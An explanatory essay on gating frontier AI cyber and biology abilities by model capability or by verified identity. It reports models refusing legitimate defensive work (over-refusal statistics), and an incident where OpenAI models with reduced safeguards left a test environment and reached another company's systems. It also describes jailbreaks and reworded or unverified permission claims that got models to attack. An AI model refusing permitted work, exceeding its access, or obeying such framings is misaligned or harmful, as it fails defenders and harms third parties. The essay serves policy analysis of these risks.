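# Frontier AI access: should it depend on who the user is or on what the model can do?

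## What does it mean to decide access by capability or by identity?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The best known in 2026 include OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models. These models write software, and one that does so well can also find mistakes in it, including mistakes that let an outsider break in. Developers and governments therefore have to decide who may use that ability. They can limit it for everybody, or check who people are and give it to those who pass. Most of the experience so far comes from cybersecurity, where both companies built such schemes during 2026. The same choice arises in biology, where knowledge that helps a researcher design a gene therapy may help somebody else design a dangerous virus.

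### Why finding a software flaw is dual-use

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone make it do things its owner never allowed. A proof of concept is code that triggers the flaw to show that it is real. An exploit turns the flaw into something an attacker can use, for instance to run commands on another person's computer. Anthropic restricted a model called Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 more because it could write exploits than because it could find flaws. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 41 known and already repaired flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Mythos Preview managed to run code of its own choosing in 21 of the 41 cases, and no other model did so even once in the same set-up. On a second test, with 898 flaws and two hours for each, it exploited the intended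 flaw in 157 cases, against 15 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

Defenders also want exploits, because a security team with hundreds of reported flaws needs to know which ones could really hurt it, and a working exploit shows that a flaw can. Running the exploit again after the repair shows whether the repair holds. But an attacker and a defender may type the same words. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer about to fix the code or from a thief who has obtained it. An ability that can be used for both protection and harm is called dual-use, and here the text of the request often does not reveal which use the user intends.

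### How people reach a model

Most people use a frontier model through an app or a website. Programmers use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the developer's computers. Companies often go through a cloud provider that offers the model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced Mythos Preview, lists Anthropic's own API and the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as ways to reach the model. On all these routes the model stays on a server, and somebody can refuse a request, record it or close the account. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warns that OpenAI may know less about the user, the setting and the purpose when the customer comes through another company.

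Once people can download a model, its maker can no longer enforce access rules. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and the maker of an open-weight model publishes them for people to run on their own machines. The maker cannot see what people do with their copies, stop them from retraining a copy to remove its safety features, or recall the copies. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) puts open-weight models about eight months behind the frontier, based on past trends. Cheng and colleagues expected in May 2026 that models as able as Mythos Preview would be widely available within six to twelve months. If these estimates are roughly right, limiting access to a frontier model gives defenders only months to do repair work.

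The idea of keeping a model on a server to govern its use predates the current dispute. *Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) described a middle way between publishing a model and hiding it, in which people can use the model without getting the information they would need to copy or alter it. An early example was GPT-3, which OpenAI put behind an API in 2020 and offered only to approved customers. OpenAI considered some uses safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, banned others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case.

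Shevlane also saw that a developer can limit a model's use in more than one way. To keep a model from giving medical diagnoses, the developer could leave medical texts out of its training data, which changes the model for everybody. Or it could vet customers and turn away those who want diagnoses, without changing the model. Much of the current debate is about which of these approaches to rely on.

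### Capability, identity and use

Capability-based access sets the limit by what the model can do and applies it equally to every user. The bluntest way to do this is to withhold the model. OpenAI did something close to this with GPT-2 in 2019, when it first released only the smaller versions. Shevlane calls that a very imprecise control because the smaller versions were worse at nearly everything. Developers can also train an ability out of a model or add a safeguard classifier, a separate program that reads requests or answers and blocks those it rates as dangerous. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) describes controls on a model's general functioning as more readily available but cruder than controls aimed at its cyber abilities, which do less damage to its other abilities but may need further research.

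In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that pass requests on cybersecurity, and most requests on biology and chemistry, to an older and weaker model instead of refusing them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards are triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that they sometimes catch harmless requests. Specialists call the blocking of legitimate work that resembles misuse over-refusal. The 5% figure is an average across all users and tasks, so it is a poor guide to how often the safeguards affect security professionals, whose daily work is what the classifiers look for.

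Identity-based access makes permission depend on verified facts about the user, such as legal identity, employer or profession. Banks have long made such checks, known as know-your-customer (KYC) checks, before opening an account, and OpenAI uses the same term for its own checks. A trusted access programme gives vetted users a stronger model or fewer restrictions than the public gets.

Under use control, the developer monitors what an admitted user does with the model and limits or stops it. OpenAI still refuses to help verified users steal passwords, deploy malware or break into other people's systems, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Shevlane used the phrase "use control" more broadly, for any rule about who may use a model and how. The narrower sense is useful because it separates two kinds of failure, admitting the wrong person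 and missing misuse by someone already admitted.

### One request from three people

In December 2025 the makers of React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, disclosed a critical flaw that could let an outsider run code on a website's server. Suppose three people each ask a model to write a working exploit for it. The first is a security tester at a bank who has the bank's permission to attack its site. The second is an anonymous hobbyist who wants to understand the flaw and perhaps check a small site at home. The third is a criminal looking for online shops that haven't yet installed the fix.

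Under a purely capability-based rule, the criminal, the tester and the hobbyist all get the same answer, because the developer does not check who they are. If the developer has decided that exploit-writing is too dangerous to offer, none of them gets an exploit. In an example OpenAI published about this flaw, the standard version of its GPT-5.5 model declined to write the exploit and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. That help is little use to the criminal, and it is not quite enough for the tester, since a scanner can show that the bank runs an affected version but not whether an attacker would get in. If the developer has decided instead that the model's skill adds too little to the danger to justify a limit, all three receive the exploit.

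An identity-based rule gives the exploit to the tester, who can prove a name and an employer. With the settings that OpenAI reserves for verified defenders, GPT-5.5 answered the React request with a deliberately vulnerable test server, code to attack it and written instructions. A criminal who will not prove their identity gets the standard refusal, and so does an anonymous hobbyist, because the developer cannot tell the two apart. Refusing a legitimate user is called a false rejection. A false acceptance occurs when a criminal gets the exploit by using a stolen identity or a real job at a security firm. A hobbyist who is willing to give a name might pass a check open to individuals but would not qualify for a programme for invited organisations.

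A developer that relied only on use control would let all three start using the model and judge them by what they did next. The tester runs the exploit against a copy of the bank's site and the hobbyist runs it against a machine at home, so the developer leaves both alone. The criminal asks the model to run it against a list of shops, which monitoring may catch. But because an exploit is text, the criminal could instead copy it and run it elsewhere, where the developer can't see it. Monitoring therefore works best when the model itself carries out the attack.

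In a further step of OpenAI's demonstration, the user asked to try the exploit on a live website. The version for verified defenders declined and offered to help check systems that the user's organisation owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for a smaller group under stricter verification, built the attack and confirmed it on a local test machine. A bank's tester may need that capability, but verifying the tester's name and employer does not establish that the website belongs to the bank. Somebody has to check separately that the tester has permission to attack that particular target.

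### Whether to restrict, and whom to exempt

A model's capabilities determine whether it needs a restriction, and identity then determines which users are exempt. A model that could not write exploits, for example, would need no rule about them, and nobody should have to prove where they work to get a letter corrected.

Anthropic's June release based access on both capability and identity. Anthropic added safeguards because of what the model can do, and it lifts the cybersecurity ones for approved defenders and infrastructure providers. These customers get the model as Claude Mythos 5, while the public gets the same underlying model as Fable 5, with all the classifiers in place.

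Researchers had outlined this combination a year earlier. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that restricting a whole model to a small group also withholds its harmless abilities, and that removing a dual-use ability entirely could make the model useless to legitimate researchers. One alternative it describes is to give many people access to the model and check for permission only when someone uses the dual-use ability. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes sorting sensitive topics by risk and requiring different proof at different levels. Its examples from pathogen biology include an identity check and a biosafety certificate.

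The dispute is about whether developers should rely more on restricting what the model will do or on checking who the user is. If a classifier could distinguish security testers from criminals by their requests, few people would need an exemption and identity checks would hardly matter. A developer could also block a great deal by default with little harm to defenders if identity checks were reliable and open to everyone. Neither condition holds at present, so a developer has to decide whether it would rather risk blocking defenders or helping criminals.

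OpenAI and Anthropic made different decisions about access in the spring of 2026. In April Anthropic ruled out a general release of Mythos Preview because it lacked strong enough safeguards. It gave the model to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. A week later OpenAI said it was expanding its own programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, and that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The decisions differed partly because OpenAI was loosening the limits on a variant of an existing model, while Anthropic was holding back a new one that it rated well above its others. By May this explained less, because GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had already released to the public with safeguards, was nearly as good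 as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). The two companies' approaches have since become more alike. Anthropic followed Fable 5 with a three-tier verification scheme for security professionals in October, and in November OpenAI offered its newest cybersecurity model, GPT-6 Cyber, to only a small number of approved customers at first, as Shao reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026).

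## Why should it matter who is asking?

In biology, as in cybersecurity, the wording of a request may not reveal its purpose. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* opens with a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher may need the answer, but so may someone who wants to alter a virus to evade antibodies. The paper places such questions in a "grey zone", where the danger depends on who is asking and why.

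### Requests that look the same

Penetration testers are hired to attack a client's systems and find the weak points. If a thief and a penetration tester send the same request, even a more accurate classifier couldn't tell them apart, because the request doesn't show which of them has permission.

Asking for a reason does not solve the problem, because the thief can claim to have the client's permission, just as the tester truthfully does. Earlier messages in the conversation are no more reliable, since the user wrote those too. An identity check adds evidence from outside the conversation, such as a passport or a professional certificate, which is harder to fake.

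Users who mean harm can also break a dangerous question into harmless-looking pieces, which researchers call a decomposition attack. A model that would refuse to explain how to help a virus escape the immune system may still answer a series of narrower questions, such as one about surface proteins. If only verified users can get the sensitive pieces, splitting up the question is no longer enough. But honest users must then verify themselves to get answers that used to be open to everyone. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* estimates that even a crude system, requiring verification for every question about pathogens, would affect only 0.85% of queries. It would affect a much larger share of a virologist's queries.

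Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) show in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that the technical content of a request reveals much about how useful it would be to an attacker. Checking a private program for syntax errors gives an attacker nothing, and checking it for common security flaws gives an attacker a little. Writing exploits for those flaws is a substantial part of an attack, and searching the internet for targets and running the exploits against them is nearly all of one. Linder and colleagues want developers to weigh the offensive risk of each request against its defensive benefit and to ignore what users say about their purpose. They had reason to distrust stated purposes, since three frontier models refused a request to collect passwords from cloud storage and wipe the logs, then complied when only the introductory words changed.

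But the content of a request for an exploit does not show whether it is legitimate, because exploits are a large part of an attack and also routine work for a penetration tester. Anthropic came to this view about its own classifiers in July 2026, when it sorted the cybersecurity uses of Fable 5 into four groups. It blocks ransomware for everyone and does not intend to block log analysis for anyone. It also tries to allow many low-risk tasks, such as scanning systems that are already public. Exploit development and penetration testing belong to a group Anthropic calls high-risk dual use, where legitimate work differs from harmful work only in who is doing it and under what authorisation. Anthropic said it expected to block that group until it had better ways to limit access to "known good actors". The argument for identity checks is strong for this group, but it does not justify checking people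 who only want help with their logs.

### How often models refuse defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the AI data company Scale AI, measured how often models refuse legitimate security work. Its 2,390 prompts came from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so all the requests were legitimate. The refusal rate was 12.2% overall, 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for the open-weight Llama 3.3. Refusals were most common where the students needed the most help. The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system against attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs.

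Models refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of the rest. They refused 21.8% of prompts in which students said they had permission, against 11.6% of prompts without such a claim. When the researchers reworded the prompts to leave out the claim, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Some of that fall could be chance, since a model that refuses once may answer when asked again. The researchers suspect that models have learned to treat claims of permission as a trick because attackers use them so often.

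The three models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often models refuse defenders in late 2026. Campbell and colleagues also counted vague, generic advice as a refusal, which raises the percentages. Their explanation for the refusals may stay valid for longer. A statistical model that knew only whether a prompt contained suspicious words and whether it claimed permission predicted refusals barely better than guessing, while one that used a numerical summary of the whole prompt's meaning predicted them well. The three models seem to refuse prompts that broadly resemble harmful requests, and a defender's questions resemble an attacker's.

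Another experiment produced the opposite error. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 runs in which four models attacked a test system after a program told them the work was authorised penetration testing. If a model objected at the start, the program repeated the claim once, and no model kept refusing after that. The models were mostly small or older and attacked a single target, so the result may not hold for the strongest systems. Nobody had verified the claim for the models, and a criminal could have made the same one. Honest students fared worse for mentioning their permission, yet here an unsupported claim of permission was enough to start an automated attack.

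Counting refusals can also miss poor work by a model that never refuses. David and Gervais (2026), in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, gave 30 defensive tasks in a sealed test environment to four open-weight models and to altered versions with weaker safety training. Results across 1,500 runs were mixed. The altered version of Google's Gemma 4 31B completed 14.0% of its tasks and the standard version only 0.7%, although neither openly refused. But it would be wrong to blame safety training for every failure on a security task, because a gap also appeared in ordinary programming, and with another model, Qwen2.5-Coder, the standard version did better.

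The evidence on the newest models comes mainly from their developer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests it considered probably harmless, as a safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. In June, Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past such safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code demonstrating one of them. The US government responded with export controls. But Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, said the prompts supported defensive work (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the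 technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless programming.

Some over-refusal comes from bad tuning, which developers can reduce without identifying users. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September 2026 model interrupts users of its programming tool on cybersecurity grounds about 60% less often per session than Fable 5 did, partly because the public may now use the model to find security flaws. Requests for penetration testing and exploit-writing still go to a weaker model unless Anthropic has vetted the user, so the remaining restriction falls largely on work whose purpose can't be judged from the text of the request.

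### OpenAI's argument for wide but verified access

OpenAI made the case for checking users in April 2026, when it expanded its trusted access programme. It argued that risk "isn't defined by the model alone" and also depends on the user, the trust signals around that user and the level of access. For riskier abilities, it wanted stronger verification, clearer signs of what users intend and a better view of what they do. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a move away from restricting what models can do and towards verifying who gets the most sensitive abilities.

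The argument is partly about fairness. Attackers also target smaller organisations, and a developer that picks its partners by hand will tend to pick organisations it already knows. These points support OpenAI's objection to deciding centrally who may defend themselves. OpenAI proposed clear criteria and automated checks so that legitimate defenders of any size could qualify.

OpenAI also argued in February that its best models should reach defenders early, because it expected many providers to soon offer models with strong cybersecurity skills, some of them open-weight. Its later action plan rejected reserving such systems for a few approved partners, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*. The plan aimed to equip trusted defenders faster than attackers could adapt.

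OpenAI still decides who gets access, though. It writes the criteria, and it initially limited GPT-5.4-Cyber, the more permissive model it announced that April, to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Published rules are better than private invitations for little-known defenders, if they can meet them. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that defenders cannot safely depend on a few frontier companies for access and need open-weight models too. The forecast about open-weight models is also an argument against checking users, because once attackers can download an equally good model, a check keeps nothing from them and still delays defenders.

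### Differential access

Researchers had already proposed choosing users to help defenders as well as to keep attackers out. *Asymmetry by Design* calls this differential access and describes three approaches, which become stricter as a model's cyber abilities grow.

- Promote access, for lower-risk abilities: the developer makes the model widely available and encourages defenders to adopt it, for instance with early access or funding.
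- Manage access, for medium-risk abilities: the developer checks who its customers are, controls what each can use and gives some defenders priority.
- Deny by default, for the highest-risk abilities: only a select few defenders get in, under close supervision.

The choice also depends on the defender. The proposal rates an organisation by how securely it can handle a powerful model and by how much others depend on it. A supplier of widely used software would score well on both. One suggested scheme would let many vetted security researchers generate exploits, under monitoring, to help secure open-source software. Under the tightest restrictions, a government might keep the strongest system to itself and use it to test other organisations' defences, so they benefit without having access to the model.

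A hospital shows the difficulty with this rating. Many people depend on it, but it may have hardly any security staff, so it badly needs help but is poorly placed to protect a dangerous tool. One answer is to give it the model's results without access to the model. In August 2026 Anthropic began running its code-scanning product on Mythos 5 (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, and cannot ask the model for an exploit. That removes some of the need to check identities, but a penetration tester who needs the exploit itself gains little.

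*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) applies a similar scale to AI in general. It would permit anonymous use of deliberately limited systems, require registration for stronger ones and reserve frontier models for vetted organisations and purposes. It also warns against tightly restricting low-risk systems out of fear of the most powerful ones. Differential access goes further than such a scale by also requiring developers to bring useful tools to defenders who would not otherwise have adopted them.

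### When a check is worth its cost

A small calculation shows how the choice between open access, a check and a ban depends on the numbers. Let b be the share of requesters who are malicious. Serving a legitimate user brings a benefit B, and serving a malicious one does harm H. A check admits a share t of the legitimate users and a share f of the malicious ones, and it costs c for each person checked. The average value per requester is then:

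- open access: (1 − b)B − bH
- a check: (1 − b)tB − bfH − c
- a ban: 0

In an invented example, one requester in a thousand is malicious (b = 0.001), and serving a legitimate user yields one unit of benefit (B = 1). The check admits 80% of legitimate users (t = 0.8) and 5% of malicious ones (f = 0.05), and it uses up a tenth of a unit per person (c = 0.1). If H is the harm from serving a malicious user, open access is worth 0.999 − 0.001H and the check is worth 0.6992 − 0.00005H.

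| Harm from one malicious user (H) | Open access | Check | Ban | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.899 | 0.694 | 0 | Open access |
| 1,000 | −0.001 | 0.649 | 0 | Check |
| 20,000 | −19.001 | −0.301 | 0 | Ban |

Open access is best while H is below about 316, the check is best from there to about 13,984, and a ban is best above that. Without a check, the developer would have to ban the ability once H passed 999, so in this example the check keeps the ability available to most legitimate users over a much wider range of H. When H is low, the check is a mistake, because turning away a fifth of the honest users and inconveniencing the rest does more harm than the few attackers would.

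By the same formula, a filter that can't tell the two groups apart is never the best choice. If it admits equal shares of both, t equals f, and its value is a fraction of the value of open access, minus the cost of running it. Admitting everyone is then better when open access does good overall, and a ban is better when it does harm. For a check to be the best choice at some level of harm, it must admit a larger share of legitimate users than of malicious ones, by a margin that covers its cost. With these numbers, that margin is about ten percentage points.

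*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* argues that verification is a clear gain if developers require it only for requests they would otherwise refuse. Legitimate users do benefit, because they can verify themselves instead of accepting a refusal. But replacing a ban with a check also lets in some attackers, and at H = 20,000 the harm they cause outweighs that benefit. The paper proposes making verification strict enough to deter nearly all attackers, which would probably turn away more legitimate users too. The paper puts the price of a basic identity check at under $2 per user. The c in the formula is higher because it also includes the user's time and the loss of privacy when a company can link a real name to sensitive questions.

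Developers rarely know b, the share of users who are malicious. In September 2026, Anthropic (2026) published an account of the misuse it had stopped since December, but it chose the most notable and novel cases, so they can't be used to estimate b. The best choice depends heavily on b. If one requester in a hundred is malicious instead of one in a thousand, the check becomes the best choice at a harm of about 31 and a ban at about 1,384.

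H is just as hard to estimate. It should count only the harm that a refusal would prevent, and attackers have other ways in. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 survey of security breaches, in which 20% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, 22% with abused login details and 16% with phishing, or deceptive messages. An attacker who can't get an exploit may buy a password instead. The worst case is much graver in biology. Anthropic accepted that Fable 5 would wrongly block many biology questions because misuse there might be catastrophic, which is how a developer would reason if it believed H was very large.

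An average can also hide the attackers who do the most harm. Linder and colleagues point out that a small fraction of cyberattacks causes a disproportionate share of the damage. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 malicious users would do 100,000 units of harm, and that one skilled group among them would do 90,000 of those. If a check admits only five of the 100 users, but those five include the skilled group, it stops 95% of the attackers and less than 10% of the harm. This is a serious weakness in the simple model, because the people best able to do damage may also be the best at obtaining false identity documents.

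The values of t and f don't stay fixed either. Criminals learn what a check requires and then steal or buy it, so f depends on what the check can prove and tends to rise over time. If f reached 50% in the original example, the check would be the best choice only for harms between about 600 and 1,398. Legitimate users can lose out even after they pass, since Anthropic warns its approved security users that they may still meet refusals and blocks on permitted work. Scoring a ban at zero also leaves out defenders' losses if attackers have another model that is nearly as good, because defenders would then face the stronger attacks without the stronger tools.

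## What is the case for the same limits on everyone?

Even a good identity check will eventually admit an attacker if enough people take it. In the invented example used earlier, the check stops 95% of malicious applicants, and only about one admitted user in 16,000 is an attacker. A programme with 5,000 users still has a 27% chance of including at least one attacker, and one with 50,000 users has a 96% chance.

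A developer can accept those odds if the worst outcome is a few hacked websites. But if one person could cause irreparable damage, no realistic check would be strict enough, and the developer would do better to withhold the ability from everyone.

Equal limits have other attractions. Nobody has to send a passport to an AI company, and no reviewer has to judge anyone's character from an application form. An unpaid software maintainer gets the same answer as a large bank's security team. Criminals also can't gain extra access by stealing an approved user's account.

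Even if everyone faces the same limits, somebody must decide which abilities are too dangerous, and a developer can still use a model that it withholds from the public. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an accident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Several of its models were running with reduced safeguards in what the company believed was an isolated test environment. They obtained login details, found an unknown flaw and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Rules about customers would not have prevented this, because OpenAI was running the models itself.

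### How developers set capability thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all define capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger security and tighter controls on release. The developer describes in advance an ability that would make serious harm much easier, then tests new models for it. If a model has the ability, the developer must add safeguards before releasing it.

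The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has two levels. In cybersecurity, a model reaches "High" if it removes an obstacle to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and designs its tests to give warning before a model reaches one. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons.

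A threshold does not by itself require the same limit for everyone. The safeguard it triggers could be a classifier that blocks exploit-writing for all users or an identity check for those who want exploits. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* makes a similar criticism of the three frameworks, which specify what developers must do as capability rises but little about who may then use it.

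Developers also apply these thresholds to their own models, which is quick, but outsiders cannot confirm the result. Lawmakers have used computing power instead. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A developer can calculate that figure before training starts, but it is a rough guide to danger because better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same computing power. MAIAM would rely mainly on tests of dangerous abilities and use computing power only to set a minimum tier.

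### The tests of Mythos Preview

Anthropic based its decision to withhold Mythos Preview on internal tests of this kind. According to Cheng and colleagues, the company was most worried by the model's ability to turn a flaw into the building blocks of an exploit and then join those blocks into a complete attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, later published its own results, which supported the decision, but Anthropic had already announced the restricted release.

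UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level exercises. No model could complete any of these before April 2025. Each exercise tests a separate skill, but a real attacker has to combine many skills, so AISI also built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that a model must take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

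The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because no staff were trying to stop the intruder and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had a way in, but AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involved industrial control systems. But AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and results were still improving near that cap, so an attacker who paid for more tokens could expect to get further.

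Some of the doubt had disappeared by May, when a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the simulations The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also become the second model to complete one of the simulations (Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). GPT-5.5 was already public, so the two companies had different access rules for models with similar test results.

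Anthropic worried mainly about exploit-writing. Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure that skill, and found that Mythos Preview was a major advance at it. A sceptic could reply that people can find many of the same flaws without Mythos, a point that Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) raises, but this doesn't address the worry about exploits.

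### An upper limit that vetting cannot lift

MAIAM proposes a limit that would apply even to the most trusted user. Its top tier is open only to vetted organisations, and nobody should build or deploy a system above that tier's ceiling under any access arrangement. The ceiling comes from a companion proposal, the SAFE AI Operating Point, which also takes account of a system's behaviour and its effects on society.

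Below the ceiling, a regulator would assign each system to a tier based on four measures: its general capability, how independently it acts, how much damage it could do in the field where people use it, and its declared purpose together with its safety record. The system would go into the highest tier that any one measure indicates. A model sold for teaching would still count as a frontier system if it could run long operations without supervision. It is sensible not to let a harmless purpose lower the tier, since a developer can declare any purpose it likes.

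A ceiling works only if tests can show when a model is above it and every capable developer respects it. MAIAM would have national AI safety institutes assign the tiers and an international standards body publish the criteria. Until governments agree on something like that, a company that stops at the ceiling cannot prevent a competitor in another country from releasing a model above it for anyone to download.

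### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models are the most serious problem for equal limits, because a limit that one developer sets on its own service does not apply to someone who runs another developer's model on their own computer. Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models are behind closed ones by counting the months between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that matches its scores.

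UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The leading open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On short hacking tasks, it matched closed models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the simulated-network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

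In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a stronger model, Kimi K3. AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it just before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a score of 32% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine. The score includes partial progress towards an exploit. Kimi K3 did not manage to run code of its own choosing on any of the tasks, while the best closed models did so on about 20. In The Last Ones it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, but it did complete the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models.

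These figures measure the best performance the testers could get from each model. As Woodward and Rogoyski point out, the testers switched off the safeguards on the American models, so the comparison is not with the versions the public can use. Kimi K3's safeguards, by contrast, did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal without an approved account may find an open-weight model that attempts attacks more useful than a stronger closed model that refuses.

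Kimi K3's results were out of date within weeks. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, with a reported ExploitBench score far higher than Kimi K3's, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The new score was close to the one Mosk (2026) gives for Mythos Preview in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, a study of the effects of the restricted release.

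| Model | Access | Month in 2026 | ExploitBench score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | June | 24% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | July | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed, public | April | 40.7% | Mosk |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | August | 54.4% | eWeek, from Z.ai |
| Mythos Preview | Closed, restricted | April | 57.2% | Mosk |
| Mythos 5 | Closed, restricted | June | 78.0% | eWeek, from Z.ai |

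Different organisations produced these scores, so small differences mean little. But Anthropic's own tests support the same conclusion. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). By the end of August, an open-weight model had therefore roughly caught up in writing exploits with the model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release in April.

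Closed models had meanwhile improved. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a different set, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The same report cites a US government estimate that GLM-5.3 lags by about four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag at six to seven months, using Epoch AI's combined index of cybersecurity scores. The difference between these estimates for the same model gives a fair idea of how uncertain such figures are.

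A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. AISI measures the length of a cybersecurity task by how long a human would need to complete it. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of task the best models complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months. If that pace held, a model four months behind the best could handle tasks a little over half as long, and one seven months behind could handle tasks about a third as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If progress has sped up, the same lag now means a larger difference in ability.

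### What a delay can buy

Some writers on AI policy use the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a restricted release and the arrival of an equally capable open-weight model. AISI calls it preparation time. Supporters of this argument don't expect a restriction to keep an ability from attackers permanently, so the restriction's value depends on what defenders do in that time.

The buffer for Mythos Preview lasted a little under five months, from Anthropic's announcement on 7 April to the publication of GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August. In May, Cheng and colleagues had expected equally capable models to become widely available in six to twelve months, but it took about three. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that comparable models "have now arrived", and argued that the restricted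 release had given defenders a head start.

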